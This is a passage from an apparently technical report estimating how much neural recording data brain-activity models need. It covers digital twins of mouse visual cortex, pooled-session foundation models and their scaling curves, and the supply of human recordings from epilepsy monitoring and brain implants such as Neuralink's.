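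They then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of video. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the same recordings. For natural videos, models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes to pass a median correlation of 0.65 in every mouse, while those trained from scratch needed more than 60. For drifting striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes, while the others needed more than an hour. Mineault and colleagues summarize the result as 16 minutes with the shared core matching 76 without it.

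The core's training data took 900 minutes to record. Using the core saves up to an hour of recording per mouse, so the time saved matches those 900 minutes after about 15 new mice. The core is most valuable when experimenters can't record for longer. In the MICrONS project, which mapped the wiring of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex after recording from it, recordings averaged only 42 minutes. The shared core raised the median correlation there from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

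None of these scores is close to an explained fraction of 80 percent. The correlations were already adjusted for noise, so squaring them roughly gives the explained fraction: 42 percent for the 0.65 on natural videos, 30 percent for the 0.55 on striped patches, and 58 percent for the best MICrONS result. Reaching 80 percent would take a correlation of about 0.89. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two to three hours per neuron should be enough for good models of mouse and macaque visual areas if a rich core is available. Wang and colleagues show that a shared core saves time, but they don't show that it can reach 80 percent in two to three hours.

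They also tested the models on five kinds of stimuli not used in training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. The shared core gave better predictions for all five, with less data from the new mice. In another experiment, with three mice and about 30,000 neurons, they compared the angle each real neuron responded to most strongly with the angle its model responded to most strongly. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11 percent of neurons most selective for angle, and 7 degrees for a wider group of 43 percent.

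### How many neurons to record

A core can describe how an area processes pictures in general, but predicting a particular neuron also requires a readout, which has to be fitted to a recording of that neuron. The number of neurons to record therefore depends on whether the goal is a good core or a model of every neuron.

To model most of the cells in a small region, the MICrONS team measured more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse over 14 successive recordings, about 10 hours in total. They recorded each neuron for well under an hour, so the model relied on its shared core to make up for the limited data per neuron.

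The evidence on how many neurons the core alone needs is mixed. Du and colleagues fitted their model to larger and larger groups of neurons and found almost no improvement, while more pictures helped a great deal. They also gave each mouse neuron its own small network, with about 32 features in the second layer and only the first layer shared. The average score was 71 percent, the same as for a similar model shared by all the neurons. First-layer filters taken from a different mouse worked equally well.

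This doesn't fit well with a formula that multiplies time by neurons, which would count 1,000 neurons recorded for ten hours the same as 10,000 recorded for one. The mismatch probably arises because neurons recorded together all responded to the same pictures. Once each neuron has responded to 30,000 pictures, data from its neighbors may improve predictions little, whereas predictions for a neuron recorded for 16 minutes can improve greatly with what the network learned from other neurons. New sessions also usually add new stimuli along with new neurons. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that time, neurons, animals and the variety of stimuli could each have a separate slope.

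The eight mice that Wang and colleagues used for their core provided roughly 124,000 neuron-hours, if the recording time was spread evenly. Multiplying that by the factor of 36 from the table gives about 4.5 million neuron-hours, which is close to the size of the 73-mouse dataset described earlier, so recordings on that scale already exist, at least for mice.

### How the estimate can go wrong

A twin can score well because its test pictures resemble the ones it learned from. Mineault and colleagues warn that this was generally true of the studies behind their curves, so their projections describe the best case. Wang and colleagues note that earlier models trained on natural videos struggled with artificial patterns. Sometimes just changing the contrast or brightness of the pictures lowers the score sharply. Researchers can detect this problem only by testing on unfamiliar stimuli, and reaching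 a given score on those may take many more hours of recording than the table shows.

The noise ceiling, an estimate of how much variance a perfect model could explain, can also be wrong. In the earlier example, 40 of the neuron's 100 units were repeatable and the twin predicted 30, for a score of 75 percent. An estimate of 50 repeatable units would lower the score to 60 percent, and an estimate of 32 would raise it to 94 percent. Such errors are likely when there are too few repeats. Some neurons may then score above 100 percent, or the average score may shift when the experimenter adds repeats.

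An inflated noise ceiling is easy to mistake for a wrong core because both scale the whole curve down by a constant factor, so it levels off too low. Comparing several cores on the same neurons helps to tell them apart. If a better core raises the plateau, the old core was at least partly responsible for the low plateau.

Researchers also choose which neurons to count. Du and colleagues kept only the 49 percent of recorded neurons, 14,504 in all, that responded reliably to the test pictures. This is common practice and makes sense for studying vision, since a model can't predict a neuron's response to pictures if it doesn't respond to them. But the 73 percent of repeatable variance that their twin explained applies only to the neurons they kept. If the twin explained 40 percent in the rest, the average over all the neurons would be 56 percent. A model of the whole area has to include the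 neurons they left out and whatever drives them besides pictures.

### Higher areas, internal states and learning

V1 is probably one of the easier areas to model. Areas further along the visual pathway receive signals that have already gone through several stages of nonlinear processing, so their cores have more to learn. Their readouts are also harder to fit. A V1 neuron responds to a fixed patch of the scene, but *Learning to cluster neuronal function* notes that this isn't necessarily true in V4. A readout that has to follow a moving patch probably needs more weights, and in the linear formula the data needed rise in proportion to the number of weights. Mineault and colleagues suggest saving data by starting from a core trained on a lower area.

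The evidence from mice is less clear. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between V1 and three higher visual areas, but they compared only four recording sessions, each with up to 76 minutes of training data. The high projection for V4 comes from different studies, done in monkeys, so some of the gap between 3 and 26 hours may reflect differences in method.

Internal states also increase the amount of recording needed. A mouse's visual neurons respond differently when it runs or becomes more alert, and *V1T* (2023) cites several studies in which behavioral measurements significantly improved predictions. The gain can be small, as when Wang and colleagues removed the module for running and pupil size and accuracy fell by only 2.8 percent. But predicting changes in alertness does little to raise a score that counts only the repeatable response to a picture. A model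 of a whole animal would need to predict those changes, and it would need recordings of responses to each stimulus in several states. Mineault and colleagues expect internal states to matter more in higher areas.

The amount of recording needed to model learning is even harder to estimate. A twin assembled from many animals does not change, while a real neuron's responses may change as the animal gains experience. To model that change, experimenters would have to record the same neurons before, during and after learning, so they could no longer simply add up hours from different days. The mice studied by Wang and colleagues watched passively and had no task to learn. Mineault and colleagues expect models that learn, and models of one individual, to need more data, but say it is difficult to forecast how much.

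## Pooling recordings from many sessions

Because a session lasts only a few hours, a dataset of thousands of hours has to combine recordings from many days and many subjects. Nearly every session contains different neurons, because inserting a probe or imaging a patch of cortex captures whatever cells happen to be there, with no labels to show what each one does. The problem is milder for electrodes that stay in place, but *Spatial Permutation-Invariant Neural Transformer for Consistent Intracortical Motor Decoding* (Fang, 2025) notes that electrode instability changes which neurons an implant records and how those neurons respond from one session to the next.

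Suppose an implant records two neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, one that fires before reaches to the left and one that fires before reaches to the right. Recordings from a hundred other monkeys can teach a model that such neurons exist and how their activity develops during a reach, but the model needs some data from this monkey to learn which of the two is which. Text doesn't have this problem, because a word has the same spelling in every document.

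A digital twin avoids the problem by giving each neuron its own readout, which is enough when neurons appear only in the output. Most neural foundation models also take neural activity as input, so they need a way to identify that input. One solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns for each neuron and attaches to that neuron's activity. Another is a layer fitted to each session, which converts the activity of whichever neurons were recorded into a standard format. Both have to be learned from the session itself, and *CalM* (2026) still lists neuron turnover among the open problems for such models.

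### How OmniMouse reads different neurons

In 2023, Mehdi Azabou and colleagues introduced POYO, which decodes behavior from many animals' recordings by treating each spike as a token with its neuron's embedding attached. A successor, POYO+, handles several decoding tasks at once and learned from about 100,000 neurons. Willeke and colleagues adapted the method for OmniMouse, which predicts neural activity as well as behavior. It processes two seconds of recording at a time:

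1. The software picks 4,096 neurons at random from one session. Each neuron's signal, interpolated to 60 samples, becomes 11 tokens of ten samples each, and neighboring tokens overlap by half.
2. Every token receives three embeddings, one for the neuron, one for the session and one for the mouse. The order of the neurons then no longer matters.
3. A mask hides part of the data. The usual target is the final second of activity in up to 3,072 neurons. The 119 masks used in training differ in whether the model can see earlier activity, other neurons, the film, or the mouse's running and pupils. With some masks it has to predict the running and pupils too.
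4. A fixed set of learned queries reads the visible tokens through cross-attention. Each query computes a weighted average of the tokens, with more weight on those that match it. Most queries cover a third of a second, and 256 of them cover the whole two seconds.
5. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, combines the results with features extracted from the film.
6. To predict a neuron, the model uses that neuron's embeddings as a new query and looks up the relevant parts of the combined result.

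If all 4,096 neurons are visible, they produce about 45,000 tokens, and comparing every token with every other would take 2 billion comparisons in each layer of the network. Step 4 reduces the tokens to at most 4,096 vectors, which need only 17 million comparisons per layer. The later layers therefore don't have to handle a varying number of neurons.

However, the embeddings need many parameters. OmniMouse has 779 million parameters specific to particular neurons, sessions and mice, and every added neuron adds more. The shared network is smaller, and Willeke and colleagues built it in five sizes, nominally from 1 million to 300 million parameters.

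### More sessions or a larger model

To compare the benefit of more data with that of a larger model, Willeke and colleagues trained models of all five sizes on the full dataset of 323 sessions from 73 mice. They also trained the 5-, 20- and 80-million-parameter versions on sets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 sessions, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They tested every model on held-out recordings from the same seven mice.

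The scores below are single-trial correlations between the predicted and the actual signal, where 1 is perfect. The behavior column averages the scores for pupil position, pupil size and running speed.

| Sessions and model size | Forecast from past activity | Forecast with film | Prediction from other neurons | Same, with film | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sessions, 5 million | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
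| 323 sessions, 1 million | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 323 sessions, 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 323 sessions, 20 million | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 323 sessions, 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 323 sessions, 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.37 means the model accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in single responses, with no correction for noise. If only a fifth of a neuron's variance were predictable, a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.45, and a model at 0.37 would account for 68 percent of the predictable variance. The true maximum correlation is unknown, and it differs between the columns because other neurons share some of the fluctuations that can't be predicted from the film.

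Willeke and colleagues call their models data-limited because enlarging the network from 80 to 300 million parameters gained almost nothing, and the test loss stopped improving or got worse as the networks overfitted. Adding more sessions kept improving the models. The larger networks gained more from the extra sessions, but they needed a minimum amount of data before they outperformed the smaller ones. Language models usually show the reverse pattern, because text is so plentiful that larger models have driven most of the progress.

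This is good evidence that a bigger network alone won't help much, but it gives only a rough idea of how much adding data would help. No set falls between 64 and 323 sessions, so the only evidence that accuracy still improves beyond 100 sessions is the 323-session result. For prediction from other neurons with film, the 5-million model gained 0.08 from about 40 times as many sessions, or roughly 0.015 per doubling. At that rate, going from 0.35 to 0.40 would take another tenfold increase, to more than 3,000 sessions. A larger network might need fewer.

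As with digital twins, better design can replace a lot of recording. When trained on the same eight sessions, OmniMouse scored 0.25 at predicting neurons' activity from that of other neurons, while MtM, an earlier model described in *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* (2024), scored 0.07. Adding the other 315 sessions raised the score of the 5-million-parameter version of OmniMouse only to 0.28. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MtM, because it was designed for electrode recordings of spikes.

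The seven test mice were also in every training set. The curves therefore show that adding recordings from other mice improves predictions for mice the model was trained on, but they give little evidence about whether it would do the same for a new mouse.

### Could larger datasets unlock new abilities?

Willeke and colleagues describe the gains from larger datasets as modest, but suggest that richer data might produce "phase transitions", in which a model suddenly acquires new abilities. They argue by analogy with language models, where small improvements in prediction have sometimes come with abilities that smaller models lacked.

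Nothing in their results looks like such a jump. Every score improved gradually as they added sessions, including the behavior scores, which gained the most. When they tested the model on masks it had never seen in training, accuracy also changed smoothly with the amount of visible activity.

This experiment probably couldn't have shown a jump, though. All the tests were correlations on the kinds of prediction the model was trained to make, and the mice only ran on a wheel and watched a screen. A new ability might be predicting how a mouse solves a task absent from the training data, but these recordings contain no such task.

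A sudden jump can also come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of the tasks, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent, so a smooth improvement in the underlying skill can look like a jump in the score. The larger problem for estimating data needs is that an expected phase transition has no curve to extrapolate, so nobody can calculate how many hours of recording it would take to reach one.

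### Smaller gains in decoding movement

Adding data helped less in a model that pools two kinds of recording. In *iBrain*, Chen, Wang and Yue (2026) pretrained a model on 3,950 hours of intracranial EEG and 3,209 hours of spikes. They then fine-tuned it to decode arm movements from recordings of monkeys and scored it by R², the share of the variance in movement that it predicts. Going from 500 to 7,160 hours of pretraining data raised R² from 0.882 to 0.914 on a reaching task called MC-Maze, and from 0.887 to 0.903 on Area2-Bump, which uses neurons that respond when something pushes the arm. The gains were smaller beyond 2,000 hours.

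Part of the reason is that MC-Maze leaves little room for improvement. The five rival models that Chen and colleagues tested all scored between 0.863 and 0.899. The extra pretraining looks better when measured by the unexplained variance, which it cut by 27 percent on MC-Maze.

Recordings from the test dataset made a much bigger difference. With full pretraining and a tenth of the labeled trials for fine-tuning, the model scored 0.817 on MC-Maze and 0.588 on Area2-Bump. Fine-tuning on ten times as many labeled trials added 0.097 and 0.315 to those scores, while 14 times as much pretraining had added 0.032 and 0.016.

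Chen and colleagues suggest that recordings from the same subject and session are so repetitive that their variety grows more slowly than their hours. One of their results fits this explanation. Adding intracranial EEG to the spikes improved the scores on all four movement tasks by 0.01 to 0.05, even though the EEG came from a different kind of sensor. But the EEG also more than doubled the hours of recording, so the improvement could have come from the added variety, the added hours, or both.

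NDT3, the third model in the Neural Data Transformer family, gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, pretrained it on 2,000 hours of spikes and movements from more than 30 monkeys and humans. It improved decoding on eight tasks, and it reliably beat models trained from scratch when Ye and colleagues had up to 1.5 hours of data from the new task. Still, they doubt that more scaling will overcome two limits in the data: sensors pick up different signals in each recording, and subjects repeat the same few movements. They are more optimistic in their poster, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, where they suggest that some tasks would improve further with larger models.

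Ye and colleagues present pooling as a tradeoff between volume and relevance. Data from the same session are the most relevant but are scarce. A developer can add data from other sessions, then other subjects, then other tasks, but the data resemble the target less at each step. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of a pooled dataset's usefulness. An hour from the subject of interest may be worth hundreds of hours from other subjects, though each additional hour from that subject adds less.

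In *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that studies reporting gains from pooling usually lack detailed curves of performance against data. They attribute weak scaling largely to hidden differences between sessions. If they are right, it may be better to choose sessions carefully than to use everything available. *Not All Sessions Are Equal* proposes a procedure for choosing them. Willeke and colleagues respond that Jiang and Chen's finding comes from one type of model and may not apply to others. In the MtM paper's tests, for example, NDT2, a predecessor of NDT3, improved from 1 to 10 sessions but little or not at all from 10 to 34. One suggested cause was a limitation of the model itself, which struggles with the long sequences that many neurons produce.

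### Intracranial EEG and repeated data

In intracranial EEG there are no individual neurons to match, but electrodes are in different places in every patient. Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER-1*, pretrained models of 13 million to 1.8 billion parameters on 5,310 hours of recordings from 37 people. They varied the amount of data, the number of people, the model size and the number of passes through the data, and fitted a scaling law:

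loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the effective number of parameters, D is the effective amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. D counts repeated data at a discount:

D = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))]

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times as much as the unique data alone, 32 passes would be worth 14 times as much, and no number of passes could be worth more than 16 times as much.

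In Han and colleagues' experiments, scores on decoding tasks generally improved up to 32 passes and declined slightly at 64. The formula can't describe that decline, because D never falls as R rises. Han and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more unique data first, train for longer second and enlarge the model last. Their conclusion about model size agrees with OmniMouse.

How much the data helped depended on whose recordings it included. Han and colleagues tested some models on BrainTreebank, a public dataset of brain recordings from children watching films. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a decoder ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

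| Pretraining data | Detecting speech | Detecting sentence onsets |
|---|---|---|
| BrainTreebank | 0.770 | 0.859 |
| Other patients, same amount | 0.710 | 0.758 |
| Other patients, 15.8 times as much | 0.840 | 0.898 |
| Other patients, 63.3 times as much | 0.847 | 0.905 |

The other patients were adults from a different country. Their recordings were less useful than BrainTreebank's own at equal volume, but more useful at 16 times the volume. Quadrupling the data after that raised the score on each task by only 0.007, well within the uncertainty of about 0.02 for speech and 0.013 for onsets.

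This flattening casts some doubt on the advice to collect data first, which is based partly on the steady fall in pretraining loss as the data grew. That loss measures how well the model fills in hidden stretches of recording. A model can get better at this without getting better at detecting speech, so a scaling law fitted to the loss may overstate the benefit of more recording for a useful task.

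Han and colleagues also varied the number of patients while keeping the total amount of recording fixed. Adding patients helped up to a point, after which having less data from each one seemed to outweigh the benefit. This is one of the few direct tests of whether to record more people or record more from each person, and it doesn't support recording as many people as possible.

### Transfer to new animals

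The clearest test of pooling is to evaluate a model on an animal that was not in its training data. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, using electrode recordings of 139 mice from many laboratories with the same equipment and task. Each mouse turned a wheel to move a pattern to the center of a screen. The dataset covers 276 brain regions and more than 800,000 neuron-hours. Models are pretrained on 126 mice and tested on the other 13.

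For behavior decoding, a model is fine-tuned on the first 40 percent of a new mouse's trials, roughly half an hour, and tested on the last 40 percent. POYO trained on that mouse alone identified its choices with 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. POYO+, pretrained on the other mice, reached 69 percent. On predicting licking, POYO scored 0.56 and POYO+ scored 0.68. Some of this improvement may come from POYO+ being trained on several tasks at once, unlike the single-mouse POYO.

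Pretraining didn't always improve performance. After extensive tuning, a small conventional network trained on one session predicted whisker movements slightly better than POYO+. MtM was the best model at filling in missing neurons but was worse at forecasting than a model with no pretraining.

The benefit also depended on how closely the pretraining resembled the test. On a test of assigning neurons to one of ten broad brain regions, scored from 0 to 1, the best model reached 0.65. Andre and colleagues had trained it specifically to recognize neurons from their activity. POYO+ reached only 0.13. A simple classifier using the intervals between spikes reached 0.52, so the recordings contained the information, but POYO+ had not learned to represent it. A model of human cognition would have to do well on many such tests, and none of the models here did well on all of them.

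None of the behavior or activity models worked on a new mouse without calibration. Even within one session, Andre and colleagues found it so hard to predict late activity from early data that they could barely tell the models apart. They suspect that the recorded neurons don't keep a stable identity for that long. They solved this by mixing five-minute blocks for training and testing. Any estimate of the data needed for a pooled model should therefore include calibration time for each new subject, and perhaps time to repeat the calibration.

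### How to recognize real scaling

The studies seem to differ partly because their scores measure different things. Dividing each gain by the number of times the data doubled at least puts the results in a common form, the gain per doubling.

| Study and test | Increase in data | Change in score | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willeke and colleagues, neurons from other neurons and film | 8 to 323 sessions | 0.27 to 0.35 (correlation) | 0.015 |
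| Willeke and colleagues, behavior | 8 to 323 sessions | 0.59 to 0.69 (correlation) | 0.019 |
| Chen and colleagues, MC-Maze | 500 to 7,160 hours | 0.882 to 0.914 (R²) | 0.008 |
| Chen and colleagues, Area2-Bump | 500 to 7,160 hours | 0.887 to 0.903 (R²) | 0.004 |
| Han and colleagues, speech | 1 to 15.8 times BrainTreebank | 0.710 to 0.840 (AUROC) | 0.033 |
| Han and colleagues, speech | 15.8 to 63.3 times BrainTreebank | 0.840 to 0.847 (AUROC) | 0.004 |

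The OmniMouse rows are for the 5-million model. The two speech rows come from the same model and test, but their gains per doubling differ by a factor of about nine. Reporting only the smallest and largest datasets would hide this difference, so a convincing curve needs several points spread over at least a tenfold range of dataset sizes. The gains between points should also be larger than the variation between repeated runs.

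The interpretation of a scaling curve also depends on where the test subjects came from. In *BaRISTA* (2025), a model of intracranial EEG, decoding improved as its developers used more of the available pretraining data. But Han and colleagues point out that the pretraining and the tests both used BrainTreebank, which has only about 40 hours of recording. The improvement may therefore come from fitting the model to one small group of patients. If the test subjects are new, every point on the curve has to use the same amount of calibration data, because a little more of it can matter more than thousands of hours of pretraining.

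The model's design also has to stay the same. When Han and colleagues trained their own network and three older ones on BrainTreebank, scores for detecting speech ranged from 0.61 to 0.77, so if a paper changes both the design and the data, it is easy to attribute a gain to the wrong one. A curve plotted only against the number of sessions also can't show whether the gain came from the extra hours, neurons, animals or stimuli.

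Finally, a pretrained model has to beat a simple one. Earlier foundation models for intracranial EEG did worse on average than a linear decoder that read the strength of each frequency in the signal, even after pretraining on recordings from the test dataset. DIVER-1 was the first model Han and colleagues found that did better. If a model's performance rises steadily with more recordings but stays below the linear decoder's, the model is learning something from the extra recordings, but not yet enough to justify collecting them.

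## Obtaining recordings from inside human brains

Most of the single-neuron recordings described so far came from mice and monkeys. Recording individual human neurons requires surgery, and no ethics committee is likely to approve brain surgery on a healthy person just to collect training data. Such recordings therefore come from patients who already need an operation and from people with paralysis who volunteer for an implant. Doctors, researchers or companies choose where the electrodes go, almost never with an AI model in mind.

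### Epilepsy monitoring

Some people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. Before surgeons remove the brain tissue responsible, they may place electrodes in or on the brain and record seizures to locate that tissue. The electrodes stay in place for days or sometimes weeks, and many patients let researchers use the recordings or run experiments at the bedside.

Han and colleagues used recordings from 37 patients to train DIVER-1, with an average of 144 hours, or six days, per patient. An average of about 66 electrode contacts recorded at a time, for a total of 352,000 channel-hours when each contact is counted separately. Brant, an earlier model, was trained on a private collection of 281,000 channel-hours.

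Six days of recording contain much less than six days of useful activity, because patients spend some of that time sleeping, recovering from surgery and having seizures. Doctors often reduce patients' medication to encourage seizures. But patients also talk with family, eat and watch television, so the recordings cover more everyday behavior than most laboratory sessions.

The clinical team places the electrodes where it suspects the seizures begin, often in the temporal lobe, which is important for memory and hearing. Recordings from other areas are therefore scarcer. Han and colleagues point out that even two contacts in the same spot can record different signals. Technicians often measure each contact's signal against the average signal from all the patient's contacts, which depends on where the other contacts are.

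Some hospitals record single neurons by threading fine wires through the tips of the electrodes, but they usually get only tens per patient.

### Recording during surgery

Surgeons can record many more neurons at once by inserting a denser probe for a few minutes during an operation. Neuropixels, a silicon probe designed for animal research, has 960 recording sites along a shank about as thin as a hair, and can read 384 of them at a time. In 2022, teams at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of California, San Francisco, reported using the probe in patients. The San Francisco team distinguished up to about 100 neurons at once.

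A year later, San Francisco researchers reported recording 685 neurons at nine places in the superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes speech, while patients listened to sentences. If each recording lasted 20 minutes, the study produced about 230 neuron-hours, less than a ten-thousandth of the animal recordings in public archives in 2024. Researchers can choose where to record only within the area the surgeon has exposed, and often only within tissue the surgeon plans to remove.

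The American company Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for use for up to 30 days, and the company said surgeons had temporarily placed it in 37 people. With this clearance, recordings could last weeks instead of minutes, but surface electrodes mostly measure groups of neurons rather than individual ones.

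### Research implants in people with paralysis

Since 2004, academic groups have implanted electrodes for years at a time in people paralyzed by spinal injury, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The usual device is the Utah array, a chip four millimeters wide with about 100 needle-shaped electrodes. A few dozen people have received these long-term implants.

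BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, reported in 2023 on 14 participants who had lived with their arrays for a total of 12,203 days, an average of almost two and a half years each. Most of those days included little or no recording. Many research systems connect to the computer by a cable through the skin, so participants record in scheduled sessions with a technician present. If each person had recorded for four hours on two days a week, the total would be about 14,000 hours over 17 years.

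Scientists have more control over electrode placement here than in epilepsy monitoring. They have mostly chosen the hand area of motor cortex because they aim to restore movement. Some have chosen speech areas or the parietal cortex, which helps plan movements. Few of these recordings have been used to train large models so far. Only six of the subjects in Ye and colleagues' pooled recordings were human.

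### Implants that companies hope to sell

Neuralink has produced far more hours of recordings because its implant is wireless and people can use it at home all day. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down. In January 2024, a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex.

In September 2025, Asianet Newsable reported Neuralink's figures of 12 people and more than 15,000 hours of use. The company counted 21 people by the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue*. By November it claimed "30+ participants" in an announcement quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

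A hospital has confirmed some of these cases. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven people had the operation in London between October and December 2025, a third of Neuralink's January total. Most other counts come from the companies, and 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) warns that companies in this industry disclose little.

| Device | Electrodes | Position | People | Date of count |
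|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | More than 1,000 | Inside motor cortex; a newer trial targets speech | 30+ | November 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 in the first version, fewer in the second | In a vein beside motor cortex | 10 with the first version, some with the second | November 2026 |
| Paradromics Connexus | More than 400 | Inside a speech area | First trial participant | 2026 |
| Precision Neuroscience film | 1,024 | On the brain's surface | 37, temporarily | April 2025 |
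| Beinao No. 1 (China) | 128 | On the brain's surface | 3 | March 2025 |

The Beinao count is old, and the device's developers, a Beijing research institute and its partner company, said at the time that they planned ten more operations that year. NEO, another Chinese device, has only eight electrodes, which rest on the membrane around the brain.

The number of electrodes is a poor measure of how many neurons are recorded. An electrode inside the cortex may pick up one neuron, several or none, while the electrodes on Synchron's Stentrode record through the wall of a blood vessel and can't isolate single cells. The Stentrode is easier to implant, though, because doctors guide it up through the jugular vein without opening the skull.

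These programs can grow slowly. Paradromics, for example, announced that its first trial surgery was planned for the first half of 2026. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first participant, a 68-year-old woman whose disease makes her speech hard to understand, and the four-hour operation to implant the device.

### Why the supply is small

Finding people with enough to gain from an implant seems to be a bigger problem than finding operating rooms. At the London hospital's pace of seven operations in three months, 36 hospitals could give 1,000 people implants in a year. Arbaugh gained a lot from a cursor he could move by thought, because he had been operating a screen with a stick in his mouth.

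An implant would let a healthy person move a cursor only slightly faster, and few people would have brain surgery for that. Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink figures reported by Tesla Mag. The company's record with an implant is 11.32 bits per second, according to ETV Bharat (2026), which notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison with able-bodied people.

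Regulators also control the pace. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS. A company needs this kind of large study before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains experimental. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part.

The long-term risks of brain implants are still uncertain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews reports of neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery. The groups studied are small, sometimes overlap and often lack complete long-term follow-up. Neuralink said in January that it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by its device, but with only 21 people, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 13 percent.

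An implant can also stop delivering good data while still in place. Several of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and he lost control of the cursor until engineers changed the software. Neuralink says that after it changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), citing a *Wired* investigation, reports that Synchron paused its trials of the second-generation Stentrode because of a fault in the lead that carries signals from the implant. The company said the fault posed no safety problem.

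Even when the hardware works, the brain forms scar tissue around the electrodes, which can weaken the signals over months or years. Neuralink says its newer software handles drifting signals well enough to cut recalibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. That makes the implant easier to use, but the software can't recover signals from neurons that the electrodes no longer detect.

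Neuralink's engineers found that speech signals also vary with fatigue, attention and how a person imagines speaking, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. Until recently, users in the speech trial had to press a button to start and stop decoding, so hours with the implant switched on could include very little attempted speech.

To model typical human cognition, developers would also have to account for how patients' conditions and treatments affect these recordings. Epilepsy and the drugs that treat it alter brain activity. ALS damages the motor system directly, and people who have been paralyzed for years may use their motor cortex differently from people who can move. Developers could compare the recordings with scans of healthy people, but scans can't show whether individual neurons behave normally.

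### What 1,000 implanted users would provide

Suppose 1,000 people each record for four hours a day:

1,000 users × 4 hours × 365 days = 1.46 million hours a year

Four hours of recording per person per day is a reasonable assumption. Neuralink says participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data, over 9,000 of them from the first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The total grew by about 35,000 hours in the 13 months after September 2025. If an average of 22 people had implants over those months, each recorded for about four hours a day.

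Use varies widely between participants. The September 2025 figures work out to an average of 7.5 hours a day, Arbaugh has averaged about nine, and Neuralink says one medical student uses his implant for up to 17. A few heavy users can therefore account for much of the total, and later participants may use their implants less than the first ones did.

Neuralink went from 21 users to somewhat more than 30 in the ten months to November 2026. At one or two operations a month, it would need at least 40 years to reach 1,000. If the number of users doubled every year, it would take about five. Musk has announced high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*, but neither increases the number of eligible patients.

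Patrick Mineault's conversion from the 2024 workshop puts 1.46 million hours of recording at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The 10-bits-per-second calculation puts it much lower, and on that basis recording at this rate would take more than 850 years to match the information in 15 trillion text tokens.

Another reason for caution is that the implants would record relatively few different neurons. If each implant recorded 1,000 neurons, which is optimistic, a year would produce 1.46 billion neuron-hours, more than 300 times the OmniMouse dataset. But those hours would come from only about a million different neurons, fewer than half as many as in OmniMouse, recorded day after day.

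Those cells would also be in very few areas. If 950 users had electrodes in the parts of motor cortex that control the hand or speech, the other 50 would provide 73,000 hours of recordings a year for all other brain areas combined. Vision, memory and decision-making might leave some trace in motor cortex, but a model would have to infer most of what happens in the areas responsible for them.

When Arbaugh plays chess with his implant, for example, he studies the board, thinks about his next attack and then moves the cursor. The electrodes are well placed to record the activity that moves the cursor, but most of the activity behind his choice of move takes place elsewhere in the brain, so more hours of chess would mainly teach a model how people move cursors.

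The range of activities is narrow for the same reason. People use these implants to browse, type, play games and control robotic arms or wheelchairs, usually while sitting or lying down. The recordings contain few examples of running, cooking or handling tools. Synchron's chief executive has said he plans a device that reaches several brain regions at once, which would help with coverage, but the company has not yet revealed it.

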